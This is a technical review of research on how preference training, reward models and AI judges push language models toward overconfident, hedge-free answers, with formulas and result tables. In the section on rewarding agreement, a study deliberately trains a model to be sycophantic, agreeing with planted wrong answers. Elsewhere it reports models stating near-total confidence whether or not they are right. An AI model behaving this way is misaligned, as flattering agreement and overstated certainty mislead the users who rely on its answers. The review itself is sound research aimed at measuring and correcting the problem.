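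Before this training, the model gave 0.8% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in the 80 runs. Afterwards it gave them 39% in one run of the experiment and 43% in another. An outcome can win comparisons without ever happening. If a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, "middle" beats "left" whenever the cube goes right, and beats "right" whenever it goes left. All three outcomes win half their comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns them equal probabilities, although the cube never stops in the middle.

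Shi and colleagues also trained the model on the same comparisons with a likelihood that took the judge's rule into account. The probability of outcomes that never occurred stayed at about 0.5%. The comparisons contained information about the truth, but recovering it required knowing how the judge chose. Developers don't have such an exact rule for human judges.

The model in this experiment spread its probability too widely, which is the opposite of the usual error. The loss was equivalent to DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, so the tenth power from the earlier examples did not apply. Shi and colleagues did not test a smaller β or a realistic reference model. Their results support the argument's first premise, that comparisons are not records of truth, but not the claim that preference training always causes overconfidence.

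### Matching the judges instead of exaggerating them

If sharpening is the problem, changing the penalty can remove it. The divergence from the reference model has two parts. One is the entropy of the trained model, which is high when it spreads its probability over many answers. The other is the cross-entropy, which is high when it gives answers that the reference model considers improbable. The standard objective weights both by β. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy its own weight, α:

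average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimum for two answers becomes

new odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the standard result. At α = 1 the judges' odds enter unchanged, and at β = 0 the reference model has no effect. With both settings, a model trained on an 80/20 preference between two answers gives them in an 80/20 ratio. Slocum and colleagues call such a model well calibrated, but they mean that its answers match the distribution of preferences in the population.

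Calibration to opinion can conflict with calibration to fact. If 90% of people believe a myth, a model that matches them perfectly gives the myth a probability of 90%. In the example of the 70% belief and the 60/40 preference, a model trained with α = 1 would report 60% with no weight on the reference model, and 62% with β = 0.1. Both are far better than 99.3%, but the model was right 70% of the time and reported 70% before it was trained on the judges' preferences.

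Xiao, Li and colleagues arrive at the same kind of entropy term by working out which penalty would make the model reproduce the reward model's preferences. Using a version adapted to natural language, they reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These figures, too, measure agreement with preferences.

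Slocum and colleagues tested factual calibration by training a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on a large set of preference pairs, using either DPO or Soft Preference Learning. They measured the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters in MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made calibration significantly worse than in the starting model on both tests. Raising α in Soft Preference Learning reduced the calibration error, which soon fell below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed similar to DPO's. Because all the models shared a starting point, this is cleaner evidence against ordinary preference training than most comparisons of released models.

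Soft Preference Learning may not have taught the model anything about its own reliability. In theory, its optimum is the DPO optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This softens the probabilities without changing their order. Temperature scaling does the same thing for single-letter answers, so it should be able to produce much of the same improvement. Finding the α that gives the best factual calibration also requires questions with known answers, because the preference pairs don't contain that information.

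### What DPO leaves undetermined

DPO has a further problem, because its loss depends only on how the ratio between two answers changes. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer 40%, the rejected one 40% and all other answers 20%. Training could lead to either of these results:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 60% | 0.6% | 39.4% |
| Second result | 5% | 0.05% | 94.95% |

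Two models can assign different probabilities to the same answer and still have the same DPO loss. If both make the chosen answer 100 times as probable as the rejected one, and both are trained against the same reference model, their loss on that pair is identical. Comparisons between all the possible answers would determine every probability, since the probabilities must sum to one, but preference datasets usually compare only a few answers per prompt.

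Preference training can make the chosen answers less probable even while the loss is falling, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as little as 3% during training, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". In other cases it went to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% and raised that of "Yes".

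DPO is especially likely to lower the probability of the chosen answer when it is similar to the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*. Each training step has one part that raises the chosen answer's probability and another that lowers the rejected answer's, and DPO gives both the same weight. If the answers have much in common, changing the model's parameters to lower one tends to lower the other. The chosen answer loses probability whenever this decrease is larger than the increase from its own part of the step.

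Likelihood displacement can make a model more or less confident, depending on where the probability goes, but another feature of DPO favours overconfidence. Xie and colleagues observe that DPO fits the probability that one answer beats another, which is different from the probability of generating an answer. They argue that predicting preferences accurately forces the model to become overconfident. But ranking two answers correctly requires only a small gap between them. The gap keeps growing because the loss falls a little further with every increase. If each pair has a single label, the recorded preference is 100 to 0, and the formula for the optimum gives infinite odds. Only conflicting labels on similar pairs, or the end of training, can limit the odds.

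Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to control the absolute probabilities by adding a second loss to DPO. For each token in the training answers, it compares the model's highest token probability with an estimate of whether the top token is correct. The estimate depends on how far the probability of the correct token is above or below that of its strongest rival. They tested the method on Qwen3-4B with these ECEs:

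| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO with CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.151 |
| SNLI | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| ANLI | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.225 |
| TLDR | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.260 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.233 |

DPO hardly changed the average ECE here, which was about 0.25 before and after, although Parikh and colleagues present DPO as a cause of severe miscalibration. The model was already badly calibrated after supervised fine-tuning. When they trained on MMLU and tested on these five datasets, DPO raised the average ECE from 0.258 to 0.279. CATTO lowered ECE on every test in both settings, to averages of 0.212 and 0.222, with little effect on accuracy.

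Its loss is an odd choice for this purpose because it is based on the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which isn't a proper scoring rule and rewards exaggeration. Parikh and colleagues justify it by proving that the expected loss is an upper bound on ECE. When the estimate of correctness is held fixed, the loss pushes confidence up where the model predicts the right token and down where it doesn't. The improvement therefore more likely comes from the correct tokens, which add information that preference labels lack. On TLDR and Reward Bench 2, however, the "correct" option is the text marked as preferred, so these two tests partly measure calibration to preferences.

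*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibrated" to mean that the rewards implied by the model have the same scale as the true rewards, and explicitly distinguishes this from agreement between confidence and correctness. To stop the chosen answer from losing probability, the method adds two squared penalties to a DPO-style loss. These penalties pull log(π ÷ π_ref) towards 1/(2β) for the chosen answer and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the target makes the chosen answer 148 times as probable as it was under the reference model. A long text can reach that target, but a short factual answer that starts at 40% cannot, and the penalty would push it towards certainty. The "reward calibration" proposed by Chen and colleagues rebalances the two parts of the training step, and is also different from confidence calibration.

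### How far training goes

These formulas describe the end point of training, which real models may never reach because developers run a limited number of steps on a limited number of comparisons. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit divergence penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a set limit. The ECE of 0.074 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 after post-training is much smaller than the 0.29 in the worked example. The formulas show the direction in which the objective pushes a model, but we can't use them to predict a particular model's calibration error.

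Xiao, Li and colleagues object that stopping early can't remove the bias entirely, because the target itself is biased. A limit on divergence also does little to protect short answers. Moving a 70% belief to 99.3% creates a divergence of only 0.32, and moving it to complete certainty creates only 0.36, while a long answer can diverge far more through changes in wording alone. Training can also come close to the optimum. In the robot experiment, Shi and colleagues computed the optimum in advance, and with enough comparisons the trained model ended up much closer to it than to the true probabilities.

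Developers can also raise β, but this weakens the effect of every preference, including the ones they want the model to learn. A β of about 4.2 is needed to keep the 70% belief at or below 72% under a 60/40 preference. At that setting, an 80/20 preference between two equally likely answers moves the model only from 50% to 58%. If 80% of raters rejected an answer because it was rude, the model would still give that answer 42% of the time.

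The strongest argument for sharpening is that it removes noise. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate among the judges in one widely used dataset, and much of that is probably random error. A judge who picks the worse answer by mistake isn't expressing a minority view that the model should represent. In such cases, sharpening works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues found that their method performed best between the standard setting and exact proportionality. On factual questions, a majority vote helps when judges are right more often than not and make independent mistakes. If they share a mistake or a preference for confident wording, sharpening strengthens that too.

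## How human raters, reward models and AI judges reward confidence

Sharpening does the most harm when judges' preferences depend little on whether an answer is true. If judges like confident wording for its own sake, more careful raters or better AI judges might solve much of the problem without changing the training objective.

### Human raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

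| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in authoritative answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, yet crowdworkers flagged errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often as the researchers did. The researchers' figures rest on only about 60 answers per style, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Even so, the gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' error rates for authoritative answers is large.

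Other crowdworkers rated the same answers for overall quality and for assertiveness. The two ratings correlated at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may come across as more assertive. In an earlier experiment, they estimated that refusing to answer lowered the quality score more than any other kind of error, and that factual errors lowered it much less.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disliked hedging but did not favour emphatic certainty. They studied four preference datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less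 often than emphatic ones.

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements marked as certain. A model that stops hedging will therefore seem confident to users, even if it never claims to be certain.

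These counts don't prove that raters were wrong to reject hedged texts, which may often have been worse. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) separated wording from correctness by adding hedges or expressions of certainty to existing answers. Nine people judged the results against a reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Unlike these raters, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to look facts up. Reference answers could therefore remove much of the human bias toward confidence on factual questions, but many requests to an assistant have no reference answer.

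Well-placed hedges also help people. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to an AI system's wrong answers but not its right ones. People's acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the right ones. A rater who picks the more appealing of two answers may never notice this benefit.

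### How reward models treat confidence

Reward models can turn a slight preference against hedging in their training data into a strong one. Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model trained on their four datasets questions about capital cities, paired with answers that consisted only of an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide because unfinished answers are unusual input for a reward model, but it is much stronger than the slight preference in the data.

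Newer reward models also favor confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. They compared answers that began "The answer is ..." with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

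Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied confidence stated as a number. They used RewardBench, which contains about 3,000 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and compared four conditions:

- the original answers, without confidence scores;
- a chosen answer with a random low score (0 to 3) against a rejected answer with a random high score (7 to 10);
- the same chosen answer with a high score and with a low one;
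- the same rejected answer with a high score and with a low one.

The table gives the results as percentages, excluding ties. Tulu-2-DPO is a language model that can also be used as a reward model because it was trained with DPO.

| Reward model | Picks chosen answer, no scores | Picks chosen answer with low score over rejected with high | Picks high score, same chosen answer | Picks high score, same rejected answer |
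|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |

It is reasonable for reward models to favour high confidence on good answers. The last column shows the error, which is that they also favour it on bad answers, where a useful reward model would favour low confidence. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack stated confidence scores, so the reward models probably learned this from other features of the text rather than directly from raters.

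Leng and colleagues also compared the stated confidence of released models before and after preference training, which Tian and colleagues had not done. On CommonsenseQA, the supervised fine-tuned models gave a range of confidence scores, while the versions trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ones.

Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and tested them on six datasets, with and without reasoning before the answer. With ordinary PPO, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13, although they report that it degraded calibration. Better accuracy explains some of the decreases in ECE.

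The bias had a clearer effect when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, which the reward model could then reward. When Llama3-8B answered maths problems from GSM8K without reasoning, it was right 10.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.895. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 1 and its AUROC was exactly 0.5, as we would expect from a model that always states full confidence.

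### Repairs without an answer key

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs that use no correct answers. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before reinforcement learning. Each answer appears once with a random high score and once with a random low one, and the loss is

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

R is the reward for an answer with its confidence score. The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers, and the second trains it to favour low confidence on rejected ones. For Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, this reduced the share of rejected answers that got a higher reward with high confidence than with low, from 94% to 38%. The same share for chosen answers fell from 97% to 64%, so the training also weakened the useful preference for high confidence on chosen answers.

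The second repair, PPO-C, keeps the reward model but changes how training uses its scores:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with its confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the average, stating 100% adds a point and stating 0% subtracts one. If it scores one point below, stating 100% subtracts a point and stating 0% adds one. Stating 50% leaves the reward unchanged.

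These are the GSM8K results for Llama3-8B when it reasoned before answering. The last column estimates average confidence by adding ECE to accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.8% | 0.437 | 0.514 | 98.5% |
| PPO | 73.9% | 0.257 | 0.523 | 99.6% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 74.3% | 0.255 | 0.504 | 99.8% |
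| PPO-M | 77.0% | 0.191 | 0.550 | 96.1% |
| PPO-C | 76.4% | 0.155 | 0.558 | 91.8% |

Leng and colleagues highlight that PPO-M cut ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with PPO using the same confidence prompts. Compared with ordinary PPO, ECE fell by 6.6 points and accuracy rose by 3.1, so nearly half of the improvement in ECE came from getting more answers right. The PPO-M model still stated about 96% confidence on average.

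In 24 comparisons with ordinary PPO, PPO-M lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in 23 and PPO-C lowered it in all 24. AUROC improved in only 13 comparisons with PPO-M and 16 with PPO-C. Both methods reliably made the models less confident overall, but were much less reliable at helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Scores on two tests of general assistant ability changed little.

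A version of PPO-M for DPO did better at this. Leng and colleagues added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss and continued training a Mistral-7B model that had already been through DPO. AUROC rose in all 12 comparisons with the original DPO model. On GSM8K with reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718 and ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189. Ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs reached an AUROC of only 0.595 and an ECE of 0.346, so much of the improvement came from the confidence terms. A model can evidently learn something from preference data about which of its answers are right, if the pairs link confidence to the quality of the answer.

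But neither fix checks whether an answer is correct. PPO-M treats "chosen" as a sign of quality, so if raters chose a wrong answer that sounded authoritative, it trains the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer. PPO-C treats the reward model's score as a sign of quality, so it has the same problem when a wrong answer scores highly. It also compares rewards across prompts, so an answer may score above the average just because its question tends to get high rewards.

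Fein and colleagues tried to correct reward models' bias against hedging. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before computing the reward. Afterwards, the models tended to score direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where they had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The models apparently contained some information about their own reliability, but the general bias against hedging had masked it.

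The strength of this correction needs tuning. Fein and colleagues had reward models score answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence, then measured how well the highest-scoring label correlated with correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with the full correction but fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength. For a model from the Allen Institute for AI, half strength raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but the full correction reduced it to 0.10. Choosing the best strength therefore requires questions with known answers.

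Fein and colleagues also did not train a language model against the corrected rewards. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one bias can redirect training towards others, so a reward model that scores better on a test may not produce a better-calibrated assistant.

### AI judges

Replacing human raters with an AI judge can worsen the bias against hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* gave five AI judges the same kind of task as the nine people, with a reference answer for each question. The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

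| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The paper concludes that more capable judges are more robust, but GPT-4o was much more sensitive to hedging here than GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o did better when choosing between two answers, a task closer to what RLAIF requires. It picked the right answer 93.3% of the time when both were stated plainly and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged.

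Adding hedges to a model's answers can reverse which of two models an AI judge prefers, even if the judge handles hedged facts fairly well. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

More recent judges may do better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones were less swayed by padding and by the order of the answers. One of the strongest, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Combining several judges did not reliably help because their errors were not independent. The study did not test hedging. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes confidence bias in its benchmark. One example falsely claims that it is "an indisputable fact"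 that hair and nails grow after death.

RLAIF can also pass on the AI judge's overconfidence. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and the developer records the probabilities the judge gives to "A" and "B". If these are 0.48 and 0.12, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a label of 80% for A. The reward model then learns to predict 80%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.4. If the judge gave A 99% instead, the difference would be 4.6.

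Anthropic ran into this problem in its 2022 work on Constitutional AI. When the AI judge chose immediately, training on its probabilities worked much better than training on its choices alone, and the researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the judge reasoned step by step first, it usually settled on one answer, and its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A range of 20% to 80% had helped less, and without any limit the trained models gave more extreme responses.

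This limit keeps the reward difference below about 0.4, but it can't restore the judge's real uncertainty. If the judge's reasoning pushes almost every probability to 0 or 1, a close call gets the same 60/40 label as an obvious one. At a low β, sharpening can still turn a 60/40 label into near-certainty. Anthropic used the AI labels only for harmlessness, so its results don't show how the limit affects confidence in factual answers.

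### Rewarding agreement with the user

Judges can also approve of wrong answers when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested how sycophancy affects calibration by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a deliberately bad reward. The model gained 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and gained 0.2 for hedging. Language that expressed certainty earned up to 0.5 more. Sahoo compared the result with the untrained starting model and a version fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

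The test used the probabilities of the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions. Sahoo then recalibrated each model with matrix scaling, which adjusts the probabilities of all four options together. Sahoo fitted the adjustment on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800.

| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.037 |
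| Trained towards sycophancy | 0.103 | 0.042 |

The sycophantic model's slightly higher ECE before recalibration could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 against the starting model). The results also don't support Sahoo's argument that the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 after recalibration is lasting damage from the reward, because the starting model had a higher error than either, at 0.060.

They don't show that sycophancy is harmless either. The training may have been too weak, since the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training. The test could also have missed a change in stated confidence, because it measured the probabilities of answer letters while the reward targeted wording.

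### What an infallible judge would leave

Suppose a judge always knows which answers are right and doesn't care about tone. A model is right on 70% of a set of questions but can't tell which ones. The judge compares two versions of each answer, one stating 70% confidence and the other 90%. It prefers the 90% version when the answer is right and the 70% version when it is wrong. The overconfident version wins 70% of the comparisons, even though every judgement is sensible. The higher of any two confidence levels would win just as often, so the winning strategy is always to state 100%.

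Preference comparisons don't record how much better one version is. Under the Brier score, raising the stated confidence from 70% to 90% lowers the penalty by 0.08 if the answer is right and increases it by 0.32 if it is wrong. The change therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. But when the judge records only which version is better, the 90% version wins most comparisons if that chance is above 50%.

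PPO-C has a similar flaw even with a perfect reward model. Its bonus is linear in stated confidence, so expected reward is always highest at 0% or 100%. PPO-M trains on pairs that indicate only whether confidence should be high or low. Better judges can stop penalising honest hedges and make "chosen" a more reliable sign of "correct", but teaching a model to say 70% when it is right 70% of the time also requires a score that depends on the size of the error.

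## Pooled preferences and hidden context

Besides differing in how well they recognise a good answer, judges differ in who they are and what they need the answer for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example that people may prefer a cautious answer where safety is at stake but dislike the same caution in casual conversation. The third premise of the argument is that training pools such preferences into one distribution, and the fourth is that the result is then fixed in the model's weights.

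### What a pooled reward represents

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything, even a lapse of attention, that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is usually hidden because developers combine comparisons anonymously. The rater's instructions are also hidden if some raters were told to choose helpful answers and others harmless ones, and the data don't record who was told which.

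Much of the disagreement between raters has causes other than inattention. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) categorizes these causes using 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets. Raters disagreed about length and format, matters of taste, when a model should refuse, and answers that suited people with different backgrounds and goals. Sharpening can remove random errors, but it also removes these differences.

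Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all possible answers. The proof assumes a reward model that can fit any set of scores and unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of answers.

Suppose raters compare three replies to a medical question: a plain answer, the same answer with a hedge, and a refusal. Six of every ten raters rank the replies in that order. The other four like the hedged answer best, then the refusal, then the plain answer.

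| Reply | Preferred to plain | Preferred to hedged | Preferred to refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hedged | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The hedged answer gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer the plain answer to it. If the data didn't include the refusal, the plain answer would get the highest reward. A pooled reward therefore doesn't always match the majority's preference, and it depends on which other answers the raters compared.

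Pooling also loses information about how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain twenty, mentioning it adds 3.2 points on average but loses 80% of comparisons. Training at β = 0.1 would then make the chatbot almost never mention it.

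Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That condition is unlikely to hold when answers differ in confidence, because a wrong answer stated firmly can harm a few people far more than a needless hedge harms everyone else.

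### A committed and a hedged reply

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a committed reply or a hedged one, and we train it with β = 0.1. Half the comparisons come from brainstorming, where 80% of raters prefer the committed reply, and half come from medical advice, where only 30% do. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two uses.

The reward model then learns that 55% of raters prefer the committed reply. Training takes the 55-to-45 odds to the tenth power, giving 7.4 to 1, so the model commits 88% of the time in both uses. In medical advice, 70% of raters preferred the hedged reply, but patients get one only 12% of the time.

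Sharpening makes the effect of pooling much worse. At β = 1, the model would commit only 55% of the time. How confident the model sounds to one group of users would also depend on how many comparisons came from the other. If medical advice supplied 70% of the comparisons, only 45% of raters overall would prefer the committed reply, and the model would commit 12% of the time, even in brainstorming.

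If the prompt makes the use clear, the same method learns two separate preferences. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which a clue in the prompt points to the right use 90% of the time.

| What the prompt contains | Commits in brainstorming | Commits in medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of the use | 88% | 88% |
| A clue that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% |
| The use itself | 99.9999% | 0.02% |

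Even an imperfect clue to the intended use removes most of the problem. The remaining errors affect users whose prompts suggest a different use from the one they intend. For example, a patient whose question resembles brainstorming gets the committed reply almost every time.

Pooling is therefore a constraint only when the model's input doesn't indicate the context. This considerably weakens the third premise, since many prompts contain signs of how the response will be used, such as a list of symptoms or a request for ten product names.

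### What fixed weights leave open

The fourth premise confuses fixed weights with a fixed level of confidence. A model with fixed weights can assign different probabilities, and so express a different level of confidence, for every prompt. Two users are guaranteed the same distribution of replies only if the model receives the same text from both. No training method can teach a model to distinguish a nurse from a novelist if both send the same question about a dose, but training can do so if the hospital's software adds a description of the ward to the nurse's question.

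The function can respond well only if raters compared answers in the relevant context and the data records that context in a form that later prompts will also contain. Many datasets don't meet these requirements because developers discard the context and keep only the question.

Recording the context may not be enough. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that existing preference models benefited from added context but did not fully use it. They split the task into two steps, choosing a context for an ambiguous request and then judging the answers in that context. A reward model they fine-tuned on preferences with stated contexts did better on their tests than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B.

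The training contexts must also resemble those in which the model is later used. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared five preference objectives by training Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and testing it on news articles. An AI judge compared each of the model's summaries with a reference summary, and the table shows how often the judge preferred the model's summary. KTO trains on single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, and GRPO here uses a reward model.

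| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| KTO | 79.0% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

The fifth objective, ORPO, combines fine-tuning and preference training in one loss. Its win rate fell by 17 or 26 points on news articles, depending on whether separate fine-tuning came first.

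Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO, KTO and ORPO, which learn from a fixed set of examples, transfer poorly. That conclusion is too harsh for DPO, whose win rate on news articles is about the same as GRPO's. DPO's drop from Reddit posts to news articles is larger than GRPO's because it did much better on Reddit posts. The untrained model also lost 29 points between the two tests, so much of the drop may come from the tests themselves. DPO showed no drop with a second model, OLMo-3-7B, but it had hardly improved that model.

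In another test, the models learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered questions about cooking. Win rates barely changed, but the answers often kept an engineer's style. Asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey serve a purpose, one DPO model explained how they absorb fat and prevent smoke and oven fires. AI judges frequently scored such answers as helpful. A habit of committing to an answer could carry over between uses in the same way, and a test based on win rates might not detect it.

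Data from the new setting helped most. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write summaries of news articles and treated them as preferred to the original summaries. DPO's win rate on news articles rose to 78.5%, and a tenth of the data was enough for 77.1%. However, the trained models' summaries of the same article became nearly identical in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure calibration, but if factual answers became similarly uniform, any method that estimates confidence from agreement between samples would give a figure close to 100%.

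### Detecting hidden context

Developers who don't know what their data leave out can at least look for the effects. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible rewards in place of a single one. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every answer, and predicts

P(rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

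Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the means into a probability. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a large σ. For a whole dataset, the method computes

r² = variance of the means ÷ (variance of the means + average of σ²)

This is the share of the variation in rewards that the visible text explains. A low value suggests that something hidden is influencing the raters.

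Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without any label for it. A second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of reward levels, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 in the same order. r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version, because a value of 0.53 came from the combined data in the first version and from the harmlessness data alone in the second.

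Training on the combined data made a standard reward model more likely to prefer harmful answers. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each with a safe and a harmful reply. The model scored the harmful reply higher for 3.7% of these prompts when trained on harmlessness alone, and for 25.1% when trained on the combined data. The second version of the new method did so for 32.1%, but penalising answers with a wide range of rewards cut this to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

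The size of σ is hard to interpret, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale. The doubling cancels out in r². Fang, Han and colleagues address the scale problem by adding two coarse labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one.

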